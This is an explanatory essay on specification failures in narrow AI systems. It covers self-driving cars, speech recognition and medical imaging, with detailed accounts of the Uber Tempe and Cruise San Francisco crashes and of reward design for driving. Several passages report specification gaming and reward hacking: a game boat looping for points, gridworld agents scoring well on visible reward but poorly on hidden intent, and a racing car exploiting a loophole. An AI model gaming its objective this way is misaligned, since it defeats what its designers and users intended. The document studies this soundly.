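# Specification failures in self-driving cars, speech recognition and medical imaging AI

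## What does it mean to misspecify a narrow AI system?

A narrow AI system does one specific job, such as driving a car within an area its makers have mapped, turning speech into text, or looking for signs of disease on a scan. The field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), distinguishes narrow AI from general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks. Designers misspecify a narrow system when the instructions they build into it leave out part of what they meant. The system may then follow those instructions exactly, pass its test, and still do something they never wanted. For example, a speech recogniser can get 99 words in 100 right but omit the "not" from "do not take with alcohol".

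*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "specification" to mean conveying to a learning system what its designers want from it. The main tool is an objective function, a formula that scores how well or badly the model is doing. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the score if it counts errors (a loss) or raise it if it counts successes (a reward). The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. The loss is 0.01 if the model gave that answer 99% and 4.6 if it gave it 1%, whether or not the label is true.

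The formula also needs examples to run on. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the loss function and the distribution of training data as one package, which seems right, because the same loss applied to different X-rays produces a different classifier. Rudner and Toner use "specification" only for the objective function, which is too narrow for systems in use. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) discuss an automatic braking system in which a learned detector reports pedestrians with a confidence level, and a fixed rule applies the brakes when the detector reports one within a set distance. An engineer can change the system's behaviour by adjusting the training images, the confidence that counts as a detection, or the braking rule, and Bennaceur and colleagues count all of these as changes to the specification.

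The specification of a narrow AI system also includes the test it must pass. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes treating the test data as the statement of what a model must do and the training data as the design meant to achieve it. Finally, the specification includes the limits of use. For a self-driving car, these limits are called the operational design domain, and they cover the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the car to work.

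### Ideal, design and revealed

The standard terms come from a September 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, the first on DeepMind's safety research blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) describes the post as sorting safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (whether people can understand a system and keep control of it). Specification has three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they build in, usually an imperfect stand-in for the ideal. The revealed specification is what the system does in the world.

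Rudner and Toner illustrate the levels with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is to move the mug in reasonable time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot then does on a real kitchen table. The examples below, one for each kind of system, are invented.

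| System | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Carry passengers without endangering people or getting in their way | Reach the destination; touch nothing; stop when something blocks the path | Stops across a fire station's exit and waits, because a cone stands in the lane |
| Speech recogniser | Give the reader everything that matters in what the speaker said | Make as few word errors as possible, every word counting the same | Gets each "um" right and turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty milligrams" |
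| X-ray classifier | Flag patients who have pneumonia | Match labels that a program took from radiologists' reports | Flags patients whose doctors suspected pneumonia, whether or not they had it |

In *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Alexander (2018) credited DeepMind's blog with the words "ideal" and "revealed" and pointed out that the discrepancy is not peculiar to machine learning, or even to software. Rudner and Toner give an example from office life. Managers want staff to understand a subject, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session, and the staff attend but mostly ignore it.

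The scheme has two gaps where failures can occur. Designers can leave part of the ideal out of the design, or the system can fail to follow a sound design. Bad behaviour on the road or in the clinic looks the same in both cases.

### A test for specification failure

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made the difference between specification and robustness problems measurable. They built toy worlds of at most ten squares by ten, each with two scoring functions. The agent, a program that learns by trial and error, receives the reward R. It never observes the second score, R\*, which records what the designers really want. A failure is a specification problem if R and R\* differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical.

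In one of these worlds, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step, and a box stands in its path. The short route pushes the box where the agent can't move it back. A longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent could later put it back. The visible reward, R, doesn't count the box's position, while the hidden score, R\*, deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both did quite well on R but poorly on R\* in the worlds where the two differed. More training would not have fixed this, since an agent that learned R perfectly would take the short route every time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to these worlds with agents built on language models.

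Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a wrong objective function leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Anyone can therefore classify an incident by asking whether a system that met its written specification perfectly would still have caused it. If so, the incident is a specification failure, and if not, the cause lies elsewhere.

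Car engineers make a similar distinction. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software defect. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that it implicitly assumes a vehicle will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. A specification failure violates that assumption. A newer standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken, and it distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance.

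The same symptom can come from insufficient specification or insufficient performance. Suppose a car detects a stalled lorry too late to stop. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives a detection range poorly chosen for the roads in question as an example of insufficient specification. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists a front radar's limited range under insufficient performance. Either classification can be correct, and one has to read the design documents to know which applies. If the engineers specified 80 metres but stopping in time required 150, the car would hit the lorry even if the radar met the specification perfectly. If they specified 150 and the radar managed only 80, the specification was adequate but the radar's performance was not.

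Inaccuracy is the easiest failure to distinguish from misspecification. If the specification requires an object detector to find obstacles and it misses too many in ordinary conditions, the detector is not yet accurate enough. Robustness failures are harder to classify because CSET defines a robust system as one that stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and the designers may not have promised anything about those settings. Bennaceur and colleagues write the relation as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that, given assumptions D about the surroundings, the specification S should guarantee the requirement R. They then search a driving simulator for surroundings in which the guarantee fails. Their braking system failed for some child pedestrians, who look small to the camera, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. They treated extreme fog differently, as a sign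 that the limits of use had been drawn too loosely and that D therefore needed correcting.

Misuse means using a system in a way its makers did not intend. ISO's newer standard excludes deliberate abuse but includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system steers. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck whose white side its system had not distinguished from the sky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) stresses the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that monitoring his handling of the steering wheel did not ensure he was engaged. The misuse therefore involved a specification problem, because the car used steering-wheel handling as a proxy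 for attention to the road.

Raji and Dobbe conclude more broadly that accident reports rarely attribute accidents to a technical malfunction alone and mostly describe failed interactions between people, organisations and machines. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise argues that safety depends on the whole combination of people, incentives and surroundings. So although a "yes" to the question identifies a fault in the specification, it doesn't show that the fault was the main cause of the harm, or that a better specification would have been enough to prevent it.

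### Where the test gives no clear answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the case of an agent that was rewarded in a computer game if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. It still went there when the two were no longer correlated.

If the specification is the written reward, a perfect system would have collected the coin, because that is what the reward is for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes this view and classes such cases as a kind of robustness failure, which can happen even when the specification is correct. But if the specification also includes the training levels, "go to the end" fits them about as well as "get the coin" does, and a system that fits the examples perfectly could learn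 either goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) leans towards this second view, and says the failure can happen when several goals agree on the training data but differ on new data, leaving the specification "underspecified". The agent's behaviour alone can't show which reading is right, since a badly chosen reward can produce much the same failure, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes.

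The second reading is more useful for deployed narrow systems. An X-ray classifier learns what pneumonia is from labelled images rather than a written rule, and its designers could have chosen different images. A specification failure therefore includes unwanted behaviour that the design fails to rule out, as well as unwanted behaviour that it calls for. Using Shah and colleagues' vocabulary would mean counting fewer specification failures in medical imaging and more robustness failures, but the same patients would be affected.

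### Four places where intent gets lost

The simplest misspecification is an omitted case, a situation for which the design has no suitable category, rule or response. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* gives the example of a motorway pilot that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification leaves them out. Designers can add the signs, but they can't add everything, as Amodei and colleagues show with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. A penalty for breaking vases is easy to write, but the room contains many other breakable things, and an objective that omits them assigns them no value.

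Designers also go wrong by choosing a poor proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the one they care about. For example, time spent on a website is used as a proxy for user satisfaction. According to Rudner and Toner, the resulting systems appear to have learned to show some people disinformation and extremist material because it kept them on the site. In research settings, such proxies have produced what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. In the best-known case, a boat in a racing game looped round a harbour collecting points and never finished the race.

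Developers of medical AI sometimes rely on a proxy because they can't get the data they need, not because they are careless. Raji and Dobbe describe the cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build with IBM's Watson, at a cost of $62 million over five years. Health privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they based the system's advice on official guidelines and journal articles instead. That advice was often too general to help, and the project closed before any doctor trusted the system with patients.

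A system can also be misspecified through wrong labels. Engineers call the labels on their data "ground truth", though ISO/IEC notes that the term does not imply a match with the real world. Some labels are slips, as when a tired reader ticks the wrong box. Others accurately record the wrong thing. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. The data may have been a faultless record of hiring, but it was a flawed measure of merit because it carried over the company's preference for men. The tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

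Finally, several rules may fit the data equally well, as in the coin game. Training can then produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use, which is called underspecification.

These categories overlap. Amazon's label was also a proxy, and one could call the missing road signs a gap in the data. They are worth separating because they need different repairs. Relabelling data doesn't help a car that has no rule for a fire hose across the road, and adding examples won't show a system which of two rules is intended if the new examples fit both.

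### Thresholds and test scores

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Engineers measure the system's performance on a held-out test, a set of examples not used in training. An invented test might have 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 labelled as pneumonia and 900 as clear. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 80 of the pneumonia X-rays and 90 of the clear ones. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, is 80%, and its specificity, the share of negative cases it doesn't flag, is 90%. With the threshold lowered to 0.2, it might flag 95 of the pneumonia X-rays and 270 of the clear ones, which would raise sensitivity to 95% and reduce specificity to 70%. The same model would then miss 5 patients instead of 20 and raise 270 false alarms instead of 90.

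The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The invented test contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. An AUC of 0.90 means that the classifier puts 81,000 of them in the right order, while random guessing would get 45,000 right on average. Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing models but doesn't show whether a hospital has set a sensible threshold.

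All these figures measure agreement with the labels. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* describes the common practice of dividing one collection of data into a training part and a test part. The test labels are then likely to have the same errors as the training labels, and a model that reproduces those errors scores better. A held-out test therefore checks the revealed specification against the design specification, but provides very little evidence about whether the system meets the ideal specification.

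If missing a pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) assumes, the threshold for flagging a patient should be a 1% probability of pneumonia, provided the model's probabilities are sound. If the probability of pneumonia is p, leaving the patient unflagged has an expected harm of 99p and flagging has an expected harm of 1 − p, so flagging is less harmful when p exceeds 0.01.

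Many engineers would instead put the 99 to 1 weighting into the training loss, to teach the model the right priorities. Autor and colleagues tried both approaches on chest X-rays. Judged by the weighted loss, training with the weights did worse than training without them and adjusting the predictions afterwards, at every stage of training and in every run. Their explanation is that a classifier has to both learn to tell cases apart and select what to report. Heavy weights push all its predictions towards pneumonia. Distinguishing a doubtful case from a clear one then hardly lowers the loss, so training does less to teach the model the difference. They found the same result on a standard set of everyday images. Two applications don't establish a general rule, but they show that designers can know precisely what they want and write it down correctly, yet put it in the wrong part of the specification.

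### Rudner and Toner's claim about narrow systems

In 2021, Rudner and Toner wrote that specification problems in simple, circumscribed applications were "unlikely to cause major harm" for the time being, because people will often notice them quickly and the damage is likely to be limited where they don't. They also pointed out that companies often run learned models alongside explicit rules that block unwanted behaviour. They were more worried about more advanced systems in more complex settings, for which they suggested methods such as learning from human ratings, or inverse reward design, which treats the written objective only as evidence of the real one. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had been similarly unworried about systems that only make recommendations to a human user, and gave speech systems as an example.

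The claim is plausible for the uses Rudner and Toner mention, recommending products and spotting credit card fraud, but how far it applies beyond them is less clear. A robotaxi has a simple task but must carry it out in a whole city. An X-ray classifier has a much narrower task, but a missed finding can kill someone. The brief also warns that the most worrying misspecifications stay hidden in testing and become apparent only over long periods or at large scale, which is hard to reconcile with quick detection unless narrow systems are exempt. One way to check the claim is to ask how long faults in deployed cars, speech recognisers and imaging software ran before somebody noticed, and how much harm they had done by then.

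## What happens when a self-driving car meets a situation its design left out?

Self-driving cars log what they detect and decide, so after a serious crash investigators can often find which step went wrong. Two crashes have an unusually full public record. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. In both cases the car's sensors had picked up the woman several seconds before it hit her.

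### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system repeatedly detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classifies them, predicts where they will go, and plans a path that avoids them. Designers can leave something out at any of these steps. The sensors may not cover the space under the bumper, or the list of classes may not include a person on a horse. The prediction step may not account for every movement an object can make, and the planner may have no good response to an event such as a collision.

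*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, describes Uber's system. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software classified detected objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its class. For instance, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

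The software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's measured speed that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history and started again.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, the car was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about the speed limit of 45 mph. It was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and computers. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data.

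| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
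| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it lost her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed and treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it. The car slowed slightly in the last seconds, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

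The software finally recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's emergency rules then applied. These defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. It gave the operator no warning during that second, which ended 0.2 seconds before impact. After the delay, it would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

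By a rough calculation, removing the one-second pause alone would have helped very little. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. Braking could build up by only 5 m/s³, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If it had started braking at once within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at around 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. Steady braking at 7 m/s² from the same moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph and given her slightly longer to get clear.

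### What the rules were for

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second pause because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. Such maneuvers are dangerous, particularly with other traffic close behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

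Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, a British test on a closed course also found that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

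The NTSB doesn't say why the system dropped an object's history when the object's class changed. Perhaps the engineers wanted to avoid mixing up two different objects. It is harder to think of a good reason for leaving out people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The operators' training included motorised dummy pedestrians, some of them jaywalking.

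So Uber knew about the case and had prepared its staff for it, but not its software. The operator was the company's main safeguard in an emergency, and many of the design's omissions were acceptable only if she was watching the road. But she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

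The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails) had contributed, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video, although such reviews had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by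 drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The software's omissions still matter, even though the finding about the operator is fair. The NTSB itself concluded from the research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, yet a design that relies on a human monitor to handle the situations it left out requires them to do this.

Most of the fault lies in the specification. The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and the car reported no sensor failures. The classifier did perform badly, which counts as insufficient performance under ISO's newer standard. But a person pushing a bicycle at night is hard to classify, and the design made correct classification far more important than it needed to be. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected that something was moving across the road without identifying it.

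Uber's repairs fit this view. The revised software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and no longer paused before emergency braking. It braked even when that could only make a crash less severe, and it could increase braking force four times as fast. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Since it both recognised her and predicted her path, we can't tell from the simulation which change mattered most. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where sudden braking is less dangerous.

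Uber's accident record before the crash showed very little sign of the problem. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any. This case doesn't fit well with Rudner and Toner's expectation that people will often notice specification problems quickly. The operators had noticed jaywalkers, but the omission did no visible harm until a jaywalker, a poor classification and an inattentive operator coincided.

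### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise car had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned from a law firm, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines in the two documents and drew less favourable conclusions.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, threw her back into the Cruise car's lane and drove off. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged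 her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise had designed the car to make the second movement. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, to minimise safety risks and other disruption. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

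In this case the software should have made an emergency stop. According to Exponent, it tried to pull over instead because it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Just before the collision, the woman was so close that the lidars used for this classification could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The car's map also had the edge of the lane wrong, so the car set off to reach the outermost lane even though it was already there and the rule would have allowed it to stay.

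The car stopped only because the woman's body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

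Exponent identified the car's mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the dragging and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise said it had found the same in its own analysis. On this account, the rule was sound but the car's perception failed. In the recall, Cruise accordingly updated the software that detects collisions and said a car with the update would have stayed where it was.

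Koopman objects to the rule itself. The car had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her. Then it lost track of her and carried on as if she had gone. Koopman argues that a car in this position shouldn't move again until a remote operator has checked the scene, even if waiting blocks traffic. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's design.

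Koopman has the better argument, and one detail in Exponent's analysis supports him. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person. The car therefore drove on even though its software was already treating the collision as one with a person. Detecting the side of impact more accurately would have prevented this dragging, so the sensors and their processing clearly contributed. But the specification had no adequate response to the more general case in which the car has probably hit a person and hasn't located them. Exponent itself observed that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating.

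The design had another gap before the impact. About 4.8 seconds beforehand, the software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It checked whether either path would cross the car's, but not whether the two might collide with each other. Some Cruise staff later said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, using the phrase "insane hypothetical". But people do get hit by cars, and where they land is hard to predict, which is a good reason for a car to slow down when someone is hit in the next lane.

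Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. The claim about a human driver is plausible, given how long people take to respond to something unexpected at night. But the claim about the car is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the car had about two seconds to react.

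The recall covered 950 copies of the software, with production dates going back to October 2021, so the fault had been in use for up to two years. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single car would almost never have such a collision, but a fleet driving a million miles a week could expect one every ten weeks to two years.

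The aftermath may have damaged the company more than the fault alone would have. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day, but Cruise's staff didn't point it out. They relied on a video, which some officials may not have seen properly because of connection problems. California suspended the company's driverless permit on October 24. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal road safety agency's investigation, records that Cruise has since ceased operations.

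### Floods and closed freeway lanes

A design can also leave out hazards much more familiar than a person thrown from one car into the path of another. In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, issued recalls over flooded roads and closed construction zones on freeways.

A car that drives into a flood may have mistaken deep water for a wet road, or it may have detected the water but had no rule against entering it. In a construction zone, a car could also detect every cone and barrier but fail to work out that together they mean the road is closed.

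Until a company repairs the software, it can keep its cars away from the hazard by narrowing the operational design domain. This works only if someone has identified the right condition to exclude. In Tempe, Uber's test limits excluded heavy rain, accumulated snow and highways, but allowed driving at night on city roads where people crossed between junctions, even though the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing there.

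### How often driverless cars crash

These cases show how particular designs failed, but they can't show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Even counts of one company's crashes can differ. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports from the company, 1,113 of which involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and counted five collisions with pedestrians and three with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

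Waymo's own researchers compared its cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They used the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA to calculate a crash rate for the miles its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel through January 2025, and compared it with human crash rates for the same places and for similar roads and vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or involved a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate in any of the 11 types of crash.

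The comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million miles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were involved in fewer injury crashes in the areas where they operated. The result doesn't carry over to other companies, or to roads and weather that Waymo's cars had rarely encountered. It also depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups, because human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported while robotaxi companies have to report theirs. And 56.7 million miles is too few to settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths, since American drivers are involved in only a little more than one fatality per 100 million miles.

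A fleet can also have a low average injury rate despite a serious omission in its design. If Waymo's cars had a fault as rare as Cruise estimated its own to be, it would have shown up between zero and six times in those 56.7 million miles. The overall injury rate would hardly have changed, and only investigating the individual crashes would have revealed the fault.

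## How is a self-driving car told to weigh law, safety and progress?

When a delivery van blocks the lane, a self-driving car behind it can wait or cross a solid line to go round. Waiting delays the passenger and everyone behind. Going round breaks a traffic rule and adds a small risk of hitting an oncoming vehicle. The car's planner can compare the delay, the violation and the risk only if its designers have specified how much each matters.

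### Costs and weights

A common kind of planner works out a cost for each path the car could take and chooses the path with the lowest. The cost is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule breaking + w₃ × delay + w₄ × discomfort

In an invented example, a self-driving car is behind a stopped van that will move off in 60 seconds. The engineers have set penalties of 1 point per second of delay, 50 for crossing a solid line, 2 for a swerve, and 100,000 for a collision, multiplied by its probability. The car picks the option with the lowest total. Waiting adds up to 60 points. Going round the van takes 5 seconds, crosses the line, needs a swerve and carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision, which adds up to 5 + 50 + 2 + 5 = 62 points, so the car waits. If the engineers raise the delay penalty from 1 to 1.1 points per second, waiting totals 66 and going round totals 62.5, so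 the car crosses the line.

Engineers can measure how long a path takes and estimate how likely a collision is, but they can't measure how much risk is worth taking to save time. The original weights imply that the car should accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision to save one second, and whether that is fair to a cyclist coming the other way is a question about values. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents among those whose interests the weights should reflect. They add that the right balance may differ by region, and that they found no research on how to measure how well a set of weights serves all these people.

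### Crashing, parking and arriving

Researchers who train cars by trial and error usually write a reward function instead of a cost function, but the two differ only in sign. Suppose a car gains 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 for a crash and scores 0 for standing still. Driving then scores higher than standing still as long as the car averages less than one crash per 100 km. A car that drives 20,000 km in a year could crash 199 times and still score higher than a parked car.

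A penalty of 100 looks severe next to a reward of 1, which is probably why the mistake is easy to make. The penalty would have to be a million for driving to be worthwhile only when there is less than one crash per million kilometres.

Trip length also affects whether crashing scores better than staying parked. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 100 = −95, which is worse than staying parked. If it crashes halfway through a 300 km trip, it scores 150 − 100 = 50, which is better.

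Knox and colleagues applied tests of this kind to rewards from 19 papers on learned driving, and studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. The researchers propose eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 clearly included such points |
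| Preference order | A worse trip that outscores a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour that raises the score | One racing car kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attribute | A result that matters but earns or costs nothing | No count |
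| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same result | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the car drives acceptably | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the published problem | 9 of 10 |

For the risk tolerance check, Knox and colleagues calculated the probability of arrival, p, at which driving and parking score the same. For a 10 km trip under the invented reward, 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, so p ≈ 0.905. A car that crashed on nearly one trip in ten would score as well as a parked one, which again works out at one crash per 100 km. Under the most cautious of the published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score as well as a parked one.

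One objection is that a program just starting to learn crashes constantly, so if the crash penalty is too high, it will learn not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this problem in an earlier method whose only reward was a collision penalty, where standing still was often the best strategy. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a program that already drives fairly well, or begin with a low crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right, because the difficulty is in how to teach the car rather than in how bad a crash is.

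Knox and colleagues' criticism of shaping rests on the same distinction. A designer might reward a car for keeping to the centre of its lane or penalise it for changing lanes, because good drivers mostly stay centred and don't change lanes too often. But these habits are only proxies for good driving, and a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some ways of adding such hints provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail mentioned using one.

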